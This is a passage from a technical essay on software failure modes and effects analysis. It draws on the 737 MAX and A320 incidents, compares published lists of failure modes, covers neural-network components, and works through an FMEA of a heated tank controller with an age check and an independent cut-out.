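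The rating also determined how reliable the sensor had to be. According to KNKT, a major failure condition may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, while a hazardous one must be rarer than once in 10 million. From the short record of the MAX fleet, KNKT estimated about one sensor failure per million flight hours. The estimate is rough because it rests on a single failure. At that rate, a single sensor was reliable enough for a "major" rating but failed about ten times too often for a "hazardous" one.

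The rating in turn depended on assumptions about pilots. Boeing followed guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and assumed that a crew would notice the movement and respond within three seconds. It tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. As the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) points out in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the tests did not simulate the cause of the movement, a false sensor reading. Such a reading would also set off a stall warning that shakes the control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, none of which the test pilots had to deal with.

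In March 2016, after the first assessment, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees at low speed. The stabilizer's physical maximum was 4.2 degrees, so two uncorrected activations at the new limit would move it all the way. Boeing reviewed the rating and kept it. KNKT's account of that review is not quite consistent. In its factual chapter, KNKT reports a simulator rating of "minor" for the low-speed case, but in its analysis it concludes that the simulator tests never went to 2.5 degrees. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation but judged it no worse than a single activation because they expected the crew to cancel each movement.

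On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered the movement, but MCAS activated again five seconds later, and it did so more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew did not fully cancel the last few movements, and the recorder registered a pull of 103 pounds on the control column, against a regulatory limit of 75. All 189 people on board died.

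A different crew had flown the same aircraft the day before with the same false reading. They needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, then switched off the electric trim and landed safely. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after one of its sensors failed, killing 157 people. The NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane.

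In both accidents, MCAS did what its designers had specified. It received a high angle-of-attack reading with the flaps up and the autopilot off, so it moved the stabilizer. After the pilots trimmed, it waited five seconds and moved the stabilizer again because the reading was still high.

KNKT concluded that an FMEA could have identified the dependence on a single sensor. If so, the early severity rating exempted Boeing from the analysis most likely to show that the rating was too low. Any process that uses a first estimate of severity to decide how closely to examine a function has this weakness, and it is worst when the function becomes more powerful after the estimate.

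After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual to explain how a false reading could move the stabilizer, and Boeing developed a software update with further layers of protection. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers who assume that pilots will respond promptly should consider every alarm the same failure could set off. A panel of aviation authorities, the JATR (2019), suggested that poor communication may be why nobody had dealt with the change in MCAS from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive". It also restated the principle that designers should remove a hazard where they can before relying on pilots to manage it.

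### The A320 recall of 2025

A random disturbance and a software change both contributed to a more recent incident. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched nose-down in cruise near Tampa, Florida, for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), says this probably happened during a switchover between two of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers, which move control surfaces on the tail and wings. *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, in the trade publication AeroInside, reports 22 injuries.

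On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The same day, European and US regulators issued emergency orders requiring airlines to modify or replace the affected computers before further flight. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. In an alert to operators, quoted by AeroInside, Airbus identified one type of computer as vulnerable when running software version L104. The remedy was to go back to version L103+.

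The European regulator later replaced its emergency order, and EASA (2026) describes the problem as "a susceptibility introduced by a software update". The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) says only that a malfunction of the computer may have contributed to the event on the JetBlue flight. It warns that the same malfunction could move the elevators enough to overstress the aircraft.

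The Therac-25 analysts also listed particles and electrical noise among the causes of computer errors, and counted them as hardware problems. On the A320, the radiation came from outside, but the software version affected how vulnerable the computer was to it. An analyst who classifies radiation as a hardware problem may see no reason to repeat the safety analysis when only the code changes. The directives do not describe the safety analysis of the update, so it is unknown whether anyone at Airbus reasoned this way.

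### What an analysis of software failures could have exposed

In the three older cases, as with the water heater, an analyst could have filled in useful rows of the FMEA table without finding any mistake in the code.

| Machine | Failure mode of the software | Effect on the system | Existing protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Turns on the X-ray-strength beam with the turntable in the wrong position | Massive overdose | Mostly checks in the same program |
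| Ariane 5 | Stops sending valid attitude data | Loss of guidance, then of the rocket | A second unit with the same program |
| 737 MAX | Repeatedly commands nose-down trim when the aircraft does not need it | Column force beyond what the crew can hold | Quick action by pilots who face several other alarms |

The last column of these rows would have been the most useful. Without knowing which fault would trigger the failure, the designers could have added a hardware interlock, kept the inertial units sending their best estimate, or compared two sensors. AECL did much the same after the accidents, when it fitted interlocks to functions in which its inspector had found no error.

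These rows would not be enough to identify the faults themselves. Nothing in the first row leads an analyst to the race condition, which depended on the timing of keystrokes. From the second, the analyst could discover that one exception would stop both units, but would need the Ariane 5 trajectory to know that the exception would occur on a normal flight. The third could list the alarms that accompany a false sensor reading, but only trials with pilots could show how long a crew takes to understand them.

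Hindsight also makes the rows easier to write. An analyst in 1983 would have had to think of dozens of other failure modes, most of which never hurt anyone, and then persuade managers to pay for protection against them. By the end of January 1986, AECL had received two requests for an independent check on the turntable's position, one from the Canadian regulator and one from the Hamilton clinic's lawyer. It did not install the check until after three more overdoses.

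## The ways a software component can fail

A relay can stick open, stick closed or switch slowly, and these three failure modes cover most of what can go wrong with it. Nobody publishes such a list for a new program. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, gave the lack of a good model of basic software failures as one reason software FMEA had not caught on in industry.

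The usual solution is to treat the component as a black box and describe only its outputs. A program can contain any number of mistakes, but its outputs can go wrong in only a few ways. The rows for the Therac-25, Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX described failures in this way.

### Five modes from first principles

Suppose the water heater's program has two modules. The reading module sends a temperature every three minutes, and the switching module, with the faulty "equals 60" corrected, turns the heating off when it receives 60 °C or more. An analyst can compare what the reading module should have sent with what it did send. It may have sent no reading when one was due, or sent one when none was due. A reading that was due may also have come too early or too late, or had the wrong value.

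| Failure mode | Example in the reading module | Effect on the heater |
|---|---|---|
| No output | Readings stop at 55 °C | If the switching module keeps using the last reading, heating continues until the thermal cut-out acts at 85 °C |
| Unwanted output | A leftover test value of 60 arrives while the water is cold | Heating stops; cold water |
| Too early | A reading arrives before the switching module is ready, which misses it | Up to three more minutes of heating, less than one degree |
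| Too late | A reading arrives three minutes late | The same |
| Wrong value | Every reading is 20 degrees too low | Heating stops at 80 °C instead of 60 °C |

The wrong value is arguably the most dangerous of the five. If the readings stop, the cut-out eventually stops the heating. But if the readings are 20 degrees too low, the controller stops heating at 80 °C, just below the temperature at which the cut-out would act, and the heater keeps supplying scalding water.

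These five modes cover every way a single output can differ from the required one, but they are vague. "Wrong value" includes every number except the right one, so the analyst still has to think of both an error of 20 degrees, which the cut-out misses, and one of 200, which a simple range check would catch.

### The published lists

Pumfrey arrived at the same five modes by trial and error. SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) adapts HAZOP, a chemical industry method in which a team applies guide words such as "no" and "more" to each flow in a plant. SHARD applies them to flows of data. Pumfrey first gave teams precise guide words for each type of data and each way of passing it on, because the same fault can have different effects depending on how the data is passed. If a module stalls, a receiving module that reads from a shared store keeps using old data, while one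 that has to wait for each delivery stalls as well.

But engineers who tried the tailored words on an aircraft subsystem thought of important failures that fitted none of them, and said they preferred a few general words. Pumfrey had also divided wrong values into those the receiver could detect and those it could not. The team found this hard to apply because it was often unclear whether they were discussing what a design could detect in principle or what this design did detect. A later study of a braking system showed that missing and late outputs can also go undetected, so Pumfrey treated detectability separately. That left omission, commission (an unwanted output), early, late and value.

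NASA uses two tables of software failures, one for data and one for events such as commands. Data may be missing, out of range, out of sequence, overwritten or wrong. An event may fail to occur, be incorrect, or come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and the program may also halt. Order matters where commands depend on one another. In a tall building's ventilation system, for example, starting the fans before the dampers open could make the outside dampers implode, although each command is correct by itself.

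Betancourt and colleagues list four failure modes for a software module. The module may not perform its function in time, may perform it with the wrong value, may perform an unwanted function, or may interfere with another module. Interference adds a case the other three do not cover, since a module can disturb other modules while all its own outputs are correct.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made a much broader comparison. Its staff consulted experts, reviewed more than 150 documents and collected eleven sets of failure modes for digital safety systems. The NRC's *Research Information Letter 1002* compares the four modes of Betancourt and colleagues with the other ten sets. According to its summary table, 41 of the 57 entries in those ten sets fit one of the four modes.

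The matching is not always consistent. The staff counted "no function" in one set as a timing failure and "failure to actuate" in another as a wrong value. Both choices can be justified, because a missing output can be regarded either as infinitely late or as an empty value, a point Pumfrey takes from earlier research. Still, comparing counts of "timing failures" from two projects requires checking how each project sorted them.

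Erratic and intermittent outputs were among the entries that did not fit. Suppose the switching module turns the heating on and off every second. The water might stay at the right temperature, but the switching would soon wear out the relay's contacts. The fault lies in the pattern of commands, so checking each command separately would not reveal it. The NRC's merged list therefore has nine modes, including wrong duration, intermittent output and fluttering output. The staff accepted that several of these could count as special cases of the basic modes, but kept them separate because their consequences or the ways to recover from them might differ.

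NRC does not regard the nine as complete. Michael Holloway, one of the experts it consulted, said of any moderately complex system that "you can never be sure that you've got a comprehensive set". This is compatible with the claim that the five basic modes are complete, because that claim covers only one output at one moment. A real system has many outputs that follow and affect one another, and some of its failures do not pass through an output.

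The longest list comes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). *Incorporating software failure in risk analysis* draws on eight earlier publications, which together presented 170 failure modes, many of them duplicates. The abstract gives a final count of 29, but the tables contain 28 modes: six for what a function does, seven for its interaction with other functions and files, four for timing and eleven for values. Many have more specific variants; for example, a wrong value may be too high, too low, zero or the opposite of the right one.

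| List | No output | Unwanted output | Wrong time | Wrong value | Other entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARD (Pumfrey) | Omission | Commission | Early; late | Value | None |
| NASA | Missing data; omitted event; halt | Incorrect event | Wrong time or order | Out of range; wrong | Overwritten data |
| Betancourt and colleagues | Part of "not in time" | Unwanted function | Not in time | Incorrect value | Interference |
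| NRC, merged list | No output on demand | Output without demand | Wrong time; wrong duration | Incorrect value | Intermittent or fluttering output; interference; conflicting outputs |
| NTNU | Omitted function; no value | Additional function; spurious output | Early; late; wrong rate; wrong duration | Frozen, noisy, out of range, wrong type and others | Faulty voting, error handling, calls and file access |

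A long list of failure modes helps the analyst think of particular cases, such as a value that freezes, but it also makes the analysis much bigger. The NTNU team tried their list on a program of about 1,000 lines that warns the operator of an underwater robot about obstacles. They wrote 36 rows for the function that fetches data, and left out some value failures to save space. At that rate, the program's five main functions would need about 180 rows.

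Pumfrey's case for short lists is based on the experience of a few teams, and one developer and one analyst carried out the NTNU trial, so neither is enough to show which kind of list helps analysts find more hazards. A sensible compromise would be to use the five basic modes everywhere and the longer list for the few functions whose failure could hurt someone.

### Why "missing requirement" is a cause and not a mode

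Suppose the heater's specification does not state what the switching module should do when the readings stop. One programmer might keep using the last reading, so heating would continue if that reading was below 60 °C. Another might treat the missing reading as zero, so heating would always continue. A third might turn the heating off, which at worst would leave the water cold.

The requirement is missing in all three cases, but the heater behaves differently in each, so an analyst who enters "missing requirement" as the failure mode has no definite effect to record. If the analyst instead enters "leaves the heating on after the readings stop", the effect is that the water overheats, whether nobody wrote the requirement, a programmer misread it, or the compiler mistranslated the program into machine instructions.

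Betancourt and colleagues also argue that such categories don't work as failure modes, because they don't define a specific behaviour. They group the human mistakes behind software faults under four headings: a missing or incorrect requirement, a requirement wrongly translated during development, an addition that nobody specified, and the choice of a faulty ready-made component. An analyst can follow the effects of "stuck open" through a circuit because it defines one behaviour, but an unspecified addition could do almost anything. For example, debugging instructions that a programmer forgot to remove might slow the program down, use up its memory or have no noticeable effect.

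The NRC's work shows that failure modes are much simpler to list than their causes. Its staff merged eleven sets of failure modes into nine entries. They also collected ten sets of faults and fault modes, but did not try to merge them because there were so many faults. A later section covers the dispute over whether a list of failure modes can help trace a failure back to its fault.

Published lists often mix failure modes with causes and effects. The NTNU team left out deadlock, in which two processes each wait for the other, and memory errors because these are causes. They left out crashes because a crash is an effect on the whole program. NASA, however, lists a halt as a fault type, and one of the NRC's eleven sets includes "task crash". Both choices are defensible because, as with the fuel valve that cannot open, the right label depends on the level of the analysis. A program crash is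 a failure mode of the controller when the whole heater is being analysed, but an effect of a function's failure when the analysis covers only that function.

NASA's "overwritten" is harder to defend as a failure mode, because overwriting is the cause of the failure, and the failure itself is that the module receiving the data gets a wrong value or none.

### Interference through shared memory and processor time

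Describing a module by its outputs works as long as the module affects others only through those outputs. But modules on the same computer also share memory and processor time. Suppose a third module runs the heater's display, and the design diagram shows no link between it and the heating. A programming mistake could make it write past the end of its own memory and change the stored temperature limit from 60 to 90. The switching module would then compare correct readings with the wrong limit. The display module could also get stuck in a loop and take all the processor's time, so the switching module would never run.

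Such damage can stay hidden for a long time. Betancourt and colleagues describe a corrupted value that another module does not use until six months later. They also describe a real failure at the Bruce-4 nuclear reactor in Canada. In January 1990 the computer that controlled the refuelling machine interrupted its positioning routine to deal with a minor fault elsewhere in the plant. It recorded the wrong place to return to, so it resumed in the wrong part of the routine. The machine released its brake and dropped its refuelling assembly by about 0.9 metres, which damaged a fuel channel and caused a small loss of coolant.

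Interference usually looks like one of the ordinary failure modes of the affected module. A row for "the switching module leaves the heating on past 60 °C" already covers the effect of the display module's error on the water. But the row may not show that the same error can also disable other modules, including a software alarm that the analyst has listed as protection.

Analysts can address this by treating each shared resource as an item in the analysis and tracing every function that depends on it. Pumfrey developed a second method, Low-level Interaction Safety Analysis (LISA), around such resources. In the braking study, the timing of tasks on the system's three processors helped determine which processor was in charge, so Pumfrey concluded that an analysis of the application software alone would miss important causes. For the heater, useful compensating provisions would be hardware that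 prevents one module from writing to another's memory, and a timer that restarts the controller if the switching module has not run.

### The same code in every channel

Interference can cause what the NTNU team call a cascading failure, in which the failure of one element makes another fail. Identical code in redundant channels, the parallel sets of equipment that back one another up, leads to common-cause failure.

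Identical code in redundant channels requires no new failure modes. But as with the heater's two controllers, channels that run the same code on the same inputs do not count as protection for one another. Comparing their outputs does not detect the error, because the channels produce the same wrong output.

The Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona had a fault much like the heater's missing readings. Each channel of its core protection calculator, which can trigger a reactor shutdown, had redundant input cards. If these failed, the channel was supposed to trip, or signal for a shutdown. A mistake in translating this requirement during an update made the software keep using the last good value instead. The fault was discovered in May 2005 and affected every channel. Betancourt and colleagues explain that several channels could have missed a real need for shutdown if a common cause had disabled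 their sensors at the same time.

Redundant channels can also fail by disagreeing. The NRC's merged list includes Byzantine behaviour, in which a component gives different receivers conflicting information. If a faulty sensor unit reports 58 °C to one heater controller and 62 °C to the other, one keeps heating and the other stops, although both controllers work correctly. The NRC cites the 2008 case in which a single wrong bit caused Amazon's S3 storage service to fail.

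### Components trained from data

The five modes also apply to a component trained on data, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians in a car's camera images. It can miss a pedestrian, report one who is not there, place one several metres from the true position, or detect one too late for the car to brake. It differs from conventional software in why it fails and in how people determine that it has failed.

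When a conventional program gives a wrong answer on working hardware, there is a mistake in its code, data or requirements. A neural network trained to detect pedestrians can miss one in ordinary daylight even though its code does exactly what the programmers intended. Its behaviour comes from training examples, and nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers "output insufficiencies" as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ordinary code that prepares data for a neural network still comes under ISO 26262. A vision system needs both kinds of analysis, because a conventional coding mistake that swaps two colours in the image could make a good network miss people. According to *A Counterfactual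 Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025), faults in the early stages of a perception system spread to the later ones.

It is harder to decide what counts as a failure for a network than for the heater. A network that examines 30 images a second will miss a pedestrian in some of them, and one miss may do no harm if the network detects the pedestrian in the next image. A more useful failure mode would be "misses a pedestrian for half a second", or 15 images in a row. At 50 km/h the car travels about 7 metres in that time.

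An average accuracy figure can be very misleading here, because consecutive images are almost identical and a network that misses someone in one image will probably miss them in the next. A 1% miss rate would make 15 misses in a row practically impossible only if each miss were independent of the last. Failures of copies of the same model aren't independent either. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their individual failure probabilities gave the wrong answer.

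Pan and colleagues also argue that a failure definition must state the operating envelope, the inputs and conditions for which the system is intended. If the designers intended the pedestrian detector only for clear weather, missing a pedestrian in fog is outside its envelope. The analyst should then ask why the car was driving itself in fog, and add a row to the FMEA table for the function that should have prevented that.

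ISO/PAS 8800 takes a similar approach. Developers derive safety requirements from sources that include a definition of the possible inputs, safety analyses and weaknesses found in operation, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the standard assumes someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and argues that this has not happened for cars that drive themselves but may hand control back to the driver. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) considers ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning, but finds that existing standards do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks. ISO has listed the document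 for revision since February 2026.

Pan and colleagues propose an FMEA for AI systems. Their list of component failures, which includes incorrect predictions, slow responses, miscalibration and drift, needs the same sorting as the older lists. The first two are ordinary failure modes. Miscalibration means that the network's stated confidence does not match how often it is right, which amounts to a wrong value in a second output. Miscalibration is dangerous if another module uses that confidence to decide whether to brake. Drift, a change in the world since the training data were collected, is a cause rather than a mode.

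Detection is often the weakest part of such an analysis, because a wrong answer can look just like a right one. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that checks the network's outputs against formal rules and can switch the system to a safe state. A rule could catch a pedestrian who seems to jump ten metres between two images, but a rule that catches a pedestrian the network never reported is much harder to write.

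For systems that generate text, Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid, and count declining to answer as a success if the system recognises that it lacks support for an answer. Their concern is reasonable, since a system that was right by luck may be wrong next time. But if the only required output was a correct answer, there is no harmful effect to trace. In an FMEA it would be clearer to record the bad reasoning as a possible cause of later wrong answers. The heater's faulty instruction was similarly there for years before a reading went missing.

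## Carrying out a software FMEA, from the design down to the variables

A list of failure modes becomes useful once an analyst traces each one through a particular design. In 1979 Donald Reifer proposed doing this for software, beginning with the requirements and design so that analysts could work before anyone had written code. In 1993 Peter Goddard applied the idea to embedded control systems, the small computers built into machines such as cars.

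Goddard (2000), in *Software FMEA techniques*, noted that software FMEA had appeared in the technical literature for more than fifteen years, but with very little on how to apply it while designing a system. Goddard had used it on the brakes, throttle and steering of cars and called the results promising. The analyses helped identify arrangements of hardware and software that would keep the car safe without expensive processors.

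SAE turned the method into a recommended practice in 2001, taking its list of ways a variable can go wrong from Goddard's 1993 paper. The practice describes three kinds of software FMEA. A functional FMEA covers what each part of the program does, an interface FMEA covers what the parts send one another, and a detailed FMEA covers the code and its variables. Bowles and Wan's *Software failure modes and effects analysis for a small embedded control system* applies all three to a microprocessor controller with little or no hardware protection.

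According to Betancourt and colleagues, Goddard told US nuclear regulators in 2010 that software FMEA should make sure the software detects when something goes wrong in the hardware or software and keeps the system safe. He said its aim was not to check the quality of the software. An analyst can therefore assume that a module fails and study the effects without first finding a mistake in its code.

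### A tank with four software modules

Suppose a factory cleans metal parts in a tank of hot liquid. An electric element warms the liquid by 2 °C a minute, and a controller should hold it at 60 °C. The hazard is that the liquid gives off dangerous fumes above 90 °C. Unlike the domestic water heater, this tank has no thermal cut-out yet.

The controller's program has four modules:

- The **sensor module** reads a temperature probe once a second.
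- The **filter module** smooths the readings to remove electrical noise and stores the result in shared memory.
- The **control module** compares the stored temperature with 60 °C and sends an "on" or "off" command.
- The **driver** passes the command to the relay that powers the element.

The controller also has a watchdog timer that restarts it, with the relay open, if any module stops running. The watchdog checks only that the modules are running, not what they produce.

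### Ground rules and written assumptions

Before filling in any rows, the team decides what counts as a failure and how far the analysis will go. NASA writes that there are no right or wrong ground rules, as long as everyone knows them in advance. One of its sample rules treats two simultaneous failures, but not three, as credible if the result could be catastrophic. Another leaves out failures caused by human error. This keeps the work manageable, but a team that relies on an operator as a safeguard needs a separate analysis of what happens if the operator does nothing.

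The team for the tank might agree on these rules:

1. The effect that matters most is the liquid passing 90 °C.
2. Any module can fail in any of five ways, whatever the cause.
3. Analysts consider one failure at a time, and add a second if nobody could notice the first.
4. A check inside the program does not count as protection against the program's own failures.
5. An operator counts as protection only if an alarm works without the program and leaves enough time to act.

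If the team changes a rule halfway through, SAE advises it to reassess the rows it has already filled in.

NASA's advice on assumptions is to "ASSUME NOTHING" without writing it down, because colleagues who see a false assumption on paper will correct it, "sometimes loudly". In the tank example, the figure of 2 °C a minute assumes a full tank. Half as much liquid would heat twice as fast, rising from 60 to 90 °C in seven and a half minutes instead of fifteen. Someone who works on the factory floor may know that the staff often start heating before the tank is full, and could correct the assumption if it were written down.

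For the same reason, SAE wants analysts to trace each failure in every operating mode. Its example is a fault in an aircraft's landing gear, which does no harm in cruise but can be serious during landing. For the tank, the modes would include filling, heating, standing idle and draining. While the tank drains, the probe may hang in cool air above the liquid and give a low reading even though nothing has broken.

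Unlike the analysis of a relay, a software FMEA also assumes that a compiler has translated the program correctly. The analyst reads a design or source code, but the processor runs the machine instructions that the compiler produced from it. SAE therefore limits the method to projects that use certified compilers and well-defined features of the programming language. Programmers must also switch off the compiler's optimisations, which rearrange the code to make it faster, or fully understand their effect. These decisions are expensive to reverse, which is a reason to involve the safety analysts before the programmers choose their tools.

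### Breaking the program into components

What counts as a component depends on the stage of the project. According to NASA, the smallest components may be functions, such as "measure the temperature", during the requirements phase, modules or classes of objects once the team has an architecture, and individual units of code in detailed design. The analyst then draws a diagram of how the components affect one another. For the tank, this is a chain from the probe through the four modules to the relay and the element.

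If the documents are poor, the analyst has to interview the developers and draw the diagram from their answers. NASA recommends showing the diagram to people from other disciplines, because nobody on a large project understands every part. They can correct the analyst's misunderstandings of the system before anyone fills in the FMEA table based on them.

Some parts of the program need more attention than others. ECSS's *Software dependability and safety* (2017) gives the example of a satellite's star tracker, a camera that works out the satellite's orientation from the stars. Its software as a whole may be critical, but an analysis might show that only one component, which handles start-up and memory, can cause a critical failure. The developer can then reserve the most expensive checks, such as verification by an independent company, for that component.

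The analysis can leave out the other components only if they cannot disturb the critical one. If a display module can overwrite the tank's set point, for example, the analysis should include the display. ECSS warns that the usual combination of processor, operating system and programming language on European spacecraft cannot stop one component from violating or monopolising shared resources. It considers a separation kernel a promising remedy. This is a layer of software that gives each part of the program its own memory and its own share of processor time. The kernel then needs the same rigour as the most critical software running on it.

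### Filling in the rows

Each of the four modules can fail in the five ways described earlier: no output, unwanted output, too early, too late and wrong value. That makes 20 rows, or slightly more if the analyst splits "wrong value" into several cases. NASA suggests first describing how the system works normally, including how it handles the problems its designers expected. The analyst then starts with the lowest-level items and follows each failure upwards. Here are some of the rows for the tank in its original design.

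| Module and failure mode | Local effect | System effect | Detection | Compensating provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor module: no output | Filter module repeats its last result | If that result was below 60 °C, heating continues past 90 °C | Watchdog, but only if the module has stopped running | Restart with the relay open |
| Filter module: wrong value, frozen at 58 °C | Control module keeps sending "on" | Liquid rises from 60 to 90 °C in 15 minutes | None | None |
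| Filter module: wrong value, 35 degrees too low | Control module sends "off" only at a true 95 °C | Liquid passes 90 °C | None | None |
| Filter module: wrong value, 35 degrees too high | Control module sends "off" at a true 25 °C | Cold tank, dirty parts | Operator notices | None needed for safety |
| Driver: unwanted output, relay on without a command | Element keeps heating | Liquid passes 90 °C | Readings keep rising after "off", but nothing checks for this | None |
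| Driver: two seconds late | Relay opens two seconds late | Liquid overshoots by less than 0.1 degrees | None | None needed |

SAE recommends grouping failure modes that lead to the same system effect, and calls them fault equivalent when their consequences are identical. In the tank example, the failure modes in four of these six rows can end with the liquid above 90 °C, so the designers can look for one protection that works against all four.

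The system effect can be hard to fill in if another company writes the module. The supplier of a filter module may not know whether its customer is heating a tank or cooling milk, or what safety devices the machine has. ECSS tells such suppliers to write "Propagates through interfaces" and send the row back to the customer, who knows the whole system. The customer should then return the finished entry so that the supplier learns which failures are dangerous.

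### How a frozen reading overheats the tank

Suppose the liquid is at 58 °C and warming when the filter module stops accepting new readings. The module still runs once a second, and each time it stores 58. The control module compares 58 with 60 and sends "on", as designed. After one minute the liquid reaches 60 °C, when heating should stop, but the heater stays on, and fifteen minutes later the liquid reaches 90 °C.

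Nothing in the program looks abnormal during those sixteen minutes. A check for impossible temperatures would accept 58 because it is a plausible value, and the watchdog does not restart the controller because all the modules run on schedule. ECSS also distinguishes late outputs from wrong values in its classification of how software failures spread. A late output may make the receiving component miss a deadline, which a system can detect, but a wrong value spreads undetected unless the programmers have added a specific check for it.

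It would be safer if the filter module crashed, because the watchdog would restart the controller and heating would resume only with a new reading.

The row is complete without a cause, but it gives the programmers something definite to look for. They might find that the filter module rejects as noise any reading more than one degree from the last accepted one. This works well until the readings stop for, say, 40 seconds during heating. By then the liquid has warmed by 1.3 degrees, so the module rejects the next reading. The liquid keeps warming, so the module rejects all the later readings too, and the stored temperature stays at 58 °C.

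ECSS asks for separate rows for transient causes, which disappear when the software restarts, and permanent ones. In this case a restart would clear the frozen value but leave the fault in the code, so the value could freeze again at the next gap in the readings. A procedure for restarting the controller would therefore help only if staff had a way to know when to use it.

### A check on the age of the data

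The empty detection cell is the most useful part of the frozen-reading row. According to SAE, when nothing reveals a failure, the analysis should define a test that would. For a frozen reading, the obvious test is to check how old the data are.

The sensor module can attach the time to each reading. The filter module then passes on the time of the newest reading it has used, and the control module switches the heating off if that reading is more than five seconds old. The liquid warms by less than 0.2 degrees in five seconds, so the heating stops before a frozen reading can cause harm.

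The timestamp has to come from the sensor module. If the filter module instead stamped each result with the current time, the old value of 58 would look new every second, and the check would never find anything wrong. The requirement must therefore specify the age of the *reading*, because a requirement about the age of the *message* would allow this mistake.

A check is also of little use unless the designers decide what should happen when it finds a problem. ECSS makes this point about defensive programming, in which code checks its inputs before using them. Somebody has to define which sensor values count as bad, and what a piece of code should do when the code it calls returns an error. For the tank, the requirement could be to switch the heating off, sound an alarm and wait for an operator to reset the controller.

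### An independent thermal cut-out

The age check does not protect against a filter module that sends recent but wrong numbers, or a driver that leaves the relay on. The designers need a protection that works whatever the cause of the overheating. They could fit a thermal cut-out with its own temperature-sensitive part and its own contacts in the mains circuit, set to open at 80 °C. With a full tank, the cut-out would act ten minutes after the liquid passed the set point and five minutes before the liquid became dangerous.

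ECSS uses almost the same example of a compensating provision, a hardware thermostat that limits the temperature whatever the thermal control software commands. It also requires proof that a provision works and works in time, because project teams like to offer easy justifications. A common one is that engineers can correct a satellite's software from the ground. If a failure puts the satellite into a safe mode that it can survive for only seven days, ECSS accepts the correction as a provision only if the team can show that in every case it could find the cause, correct and verify the software, and upload it within that time.

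For the tank, the corresponding limit is fifteen minutes when it is full and seven and a half minutes when it is half full. An operator who walks past once an hour would not meet this limit, but a cut-out that responds in 30 seconds would, because the liquid would warm by only one or two degrees before the contacts opened.

### Why a cut-out in the same program earns no credit

A manager might point out that the controller already has the temperature reading, so the programmers could add an instruction to the control module to switch off above 80 °C. This would cost almost nothing and would look quite convincing in the compensating provisions column, where "cut-out at 80 °C" could describe either device.

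| Failure | Age check | Cut-out instruction in the program | Independent thermal cut-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter module frozen at 58 °C | Stops heating within about 5 seconds | Never acts, because the stored value is 58 | Stops heating at 80 °C |
| Filter module 35 degrees too low | No help; the readings are recent | Never acts before the liquid passes 90 °C | Stops heating at 80 °C |
| Driver leaves the relay on | No help | Sends "off", with no effect | Stops heating at 80 °C |
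| Relay contacts welded together | No help | Sends "off", with no effect | Stops heating at 80 °C |

The added instruction uses the same stored temperature, driver and relay as the rest of the program. In all four cases, the failure that causes the overheating also defeats the instruction.

The programmers could improve the cut-out by putting it in a separate module that uses the unfiltered readings. This would deal with both failures of the filter module, but a failure of the driver or the relay could still stop the cut-out from working. A single mistake in any other module could also disable both the normal control and the cut-out, because the modules share memory and processor time. An analyst who counted the cut-out as protection would have to show that no such mistake exists, and software FMEA is based on the assumption that nobody can show this.

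The ECSS rules are somewhat different but lead to a similar result. They accept software as a compensating provision, for instance a monitor that blocks dangerous outputs from another program. The monitor must meet the full standard for the function it protects, even if the monitored program can then meet a lower one. If a less critical component can make a more critical one fail, both must meet the higher standard. Putting the tank's cut-out into the existing program would therefore not allow the other modules to meet a lower standard, unless the programmers could prove that those modules cannot disturb the cut-out.

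Betancourt and colleagues recommend mechanisms outside and independent of the software to limit the effects of failures with unpredictable consequences. They also favour checks within the software, such as the age check, although these cannot rule out mistakes. Under the team's fourth rule, the age check does not count as protection because it is part of the program. It is still worth having because it stops the heating 20 degrees before the cut-out would and alerts staff that the readings have gone wrong.

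### Analysing the design again after the change

The changes add new components that can also fail. If the controller's clock stops, every reading will seem new, so the age check will never switch the heating off. The check can also act when it shouldn't. Any interruption of more than five seconds now stops production, and if this happens every week, someone may be tempted to raise the limit to ten minutes.

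The thermal cut-out also needs its own rows. If it opens at 55 °C, the parts come out dirty and somebody complains. If it has jammed shut, the fault goes unnoticed, as with the domestic heater, so the analyst adds a second failure and records a requirement to test the cut-out regularly.

SAE also recommends checking the worksheet against real tests. In a trial with water, engineers could force the filter module to keep sending 58, time the rise in temperature and see whether the cut-out opens at 80 °C. ECSS asks analysts to number their recommendations so that someone can later verify that the designers acted on each one. This matters because the people who find a problem often cannot fix it themselves. In *Infusing Reliability Techniques into Software Safety Analysis*, Shi emphasizes how the different specialists should share their findings, and reports using the approach on several aerospace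 applications.

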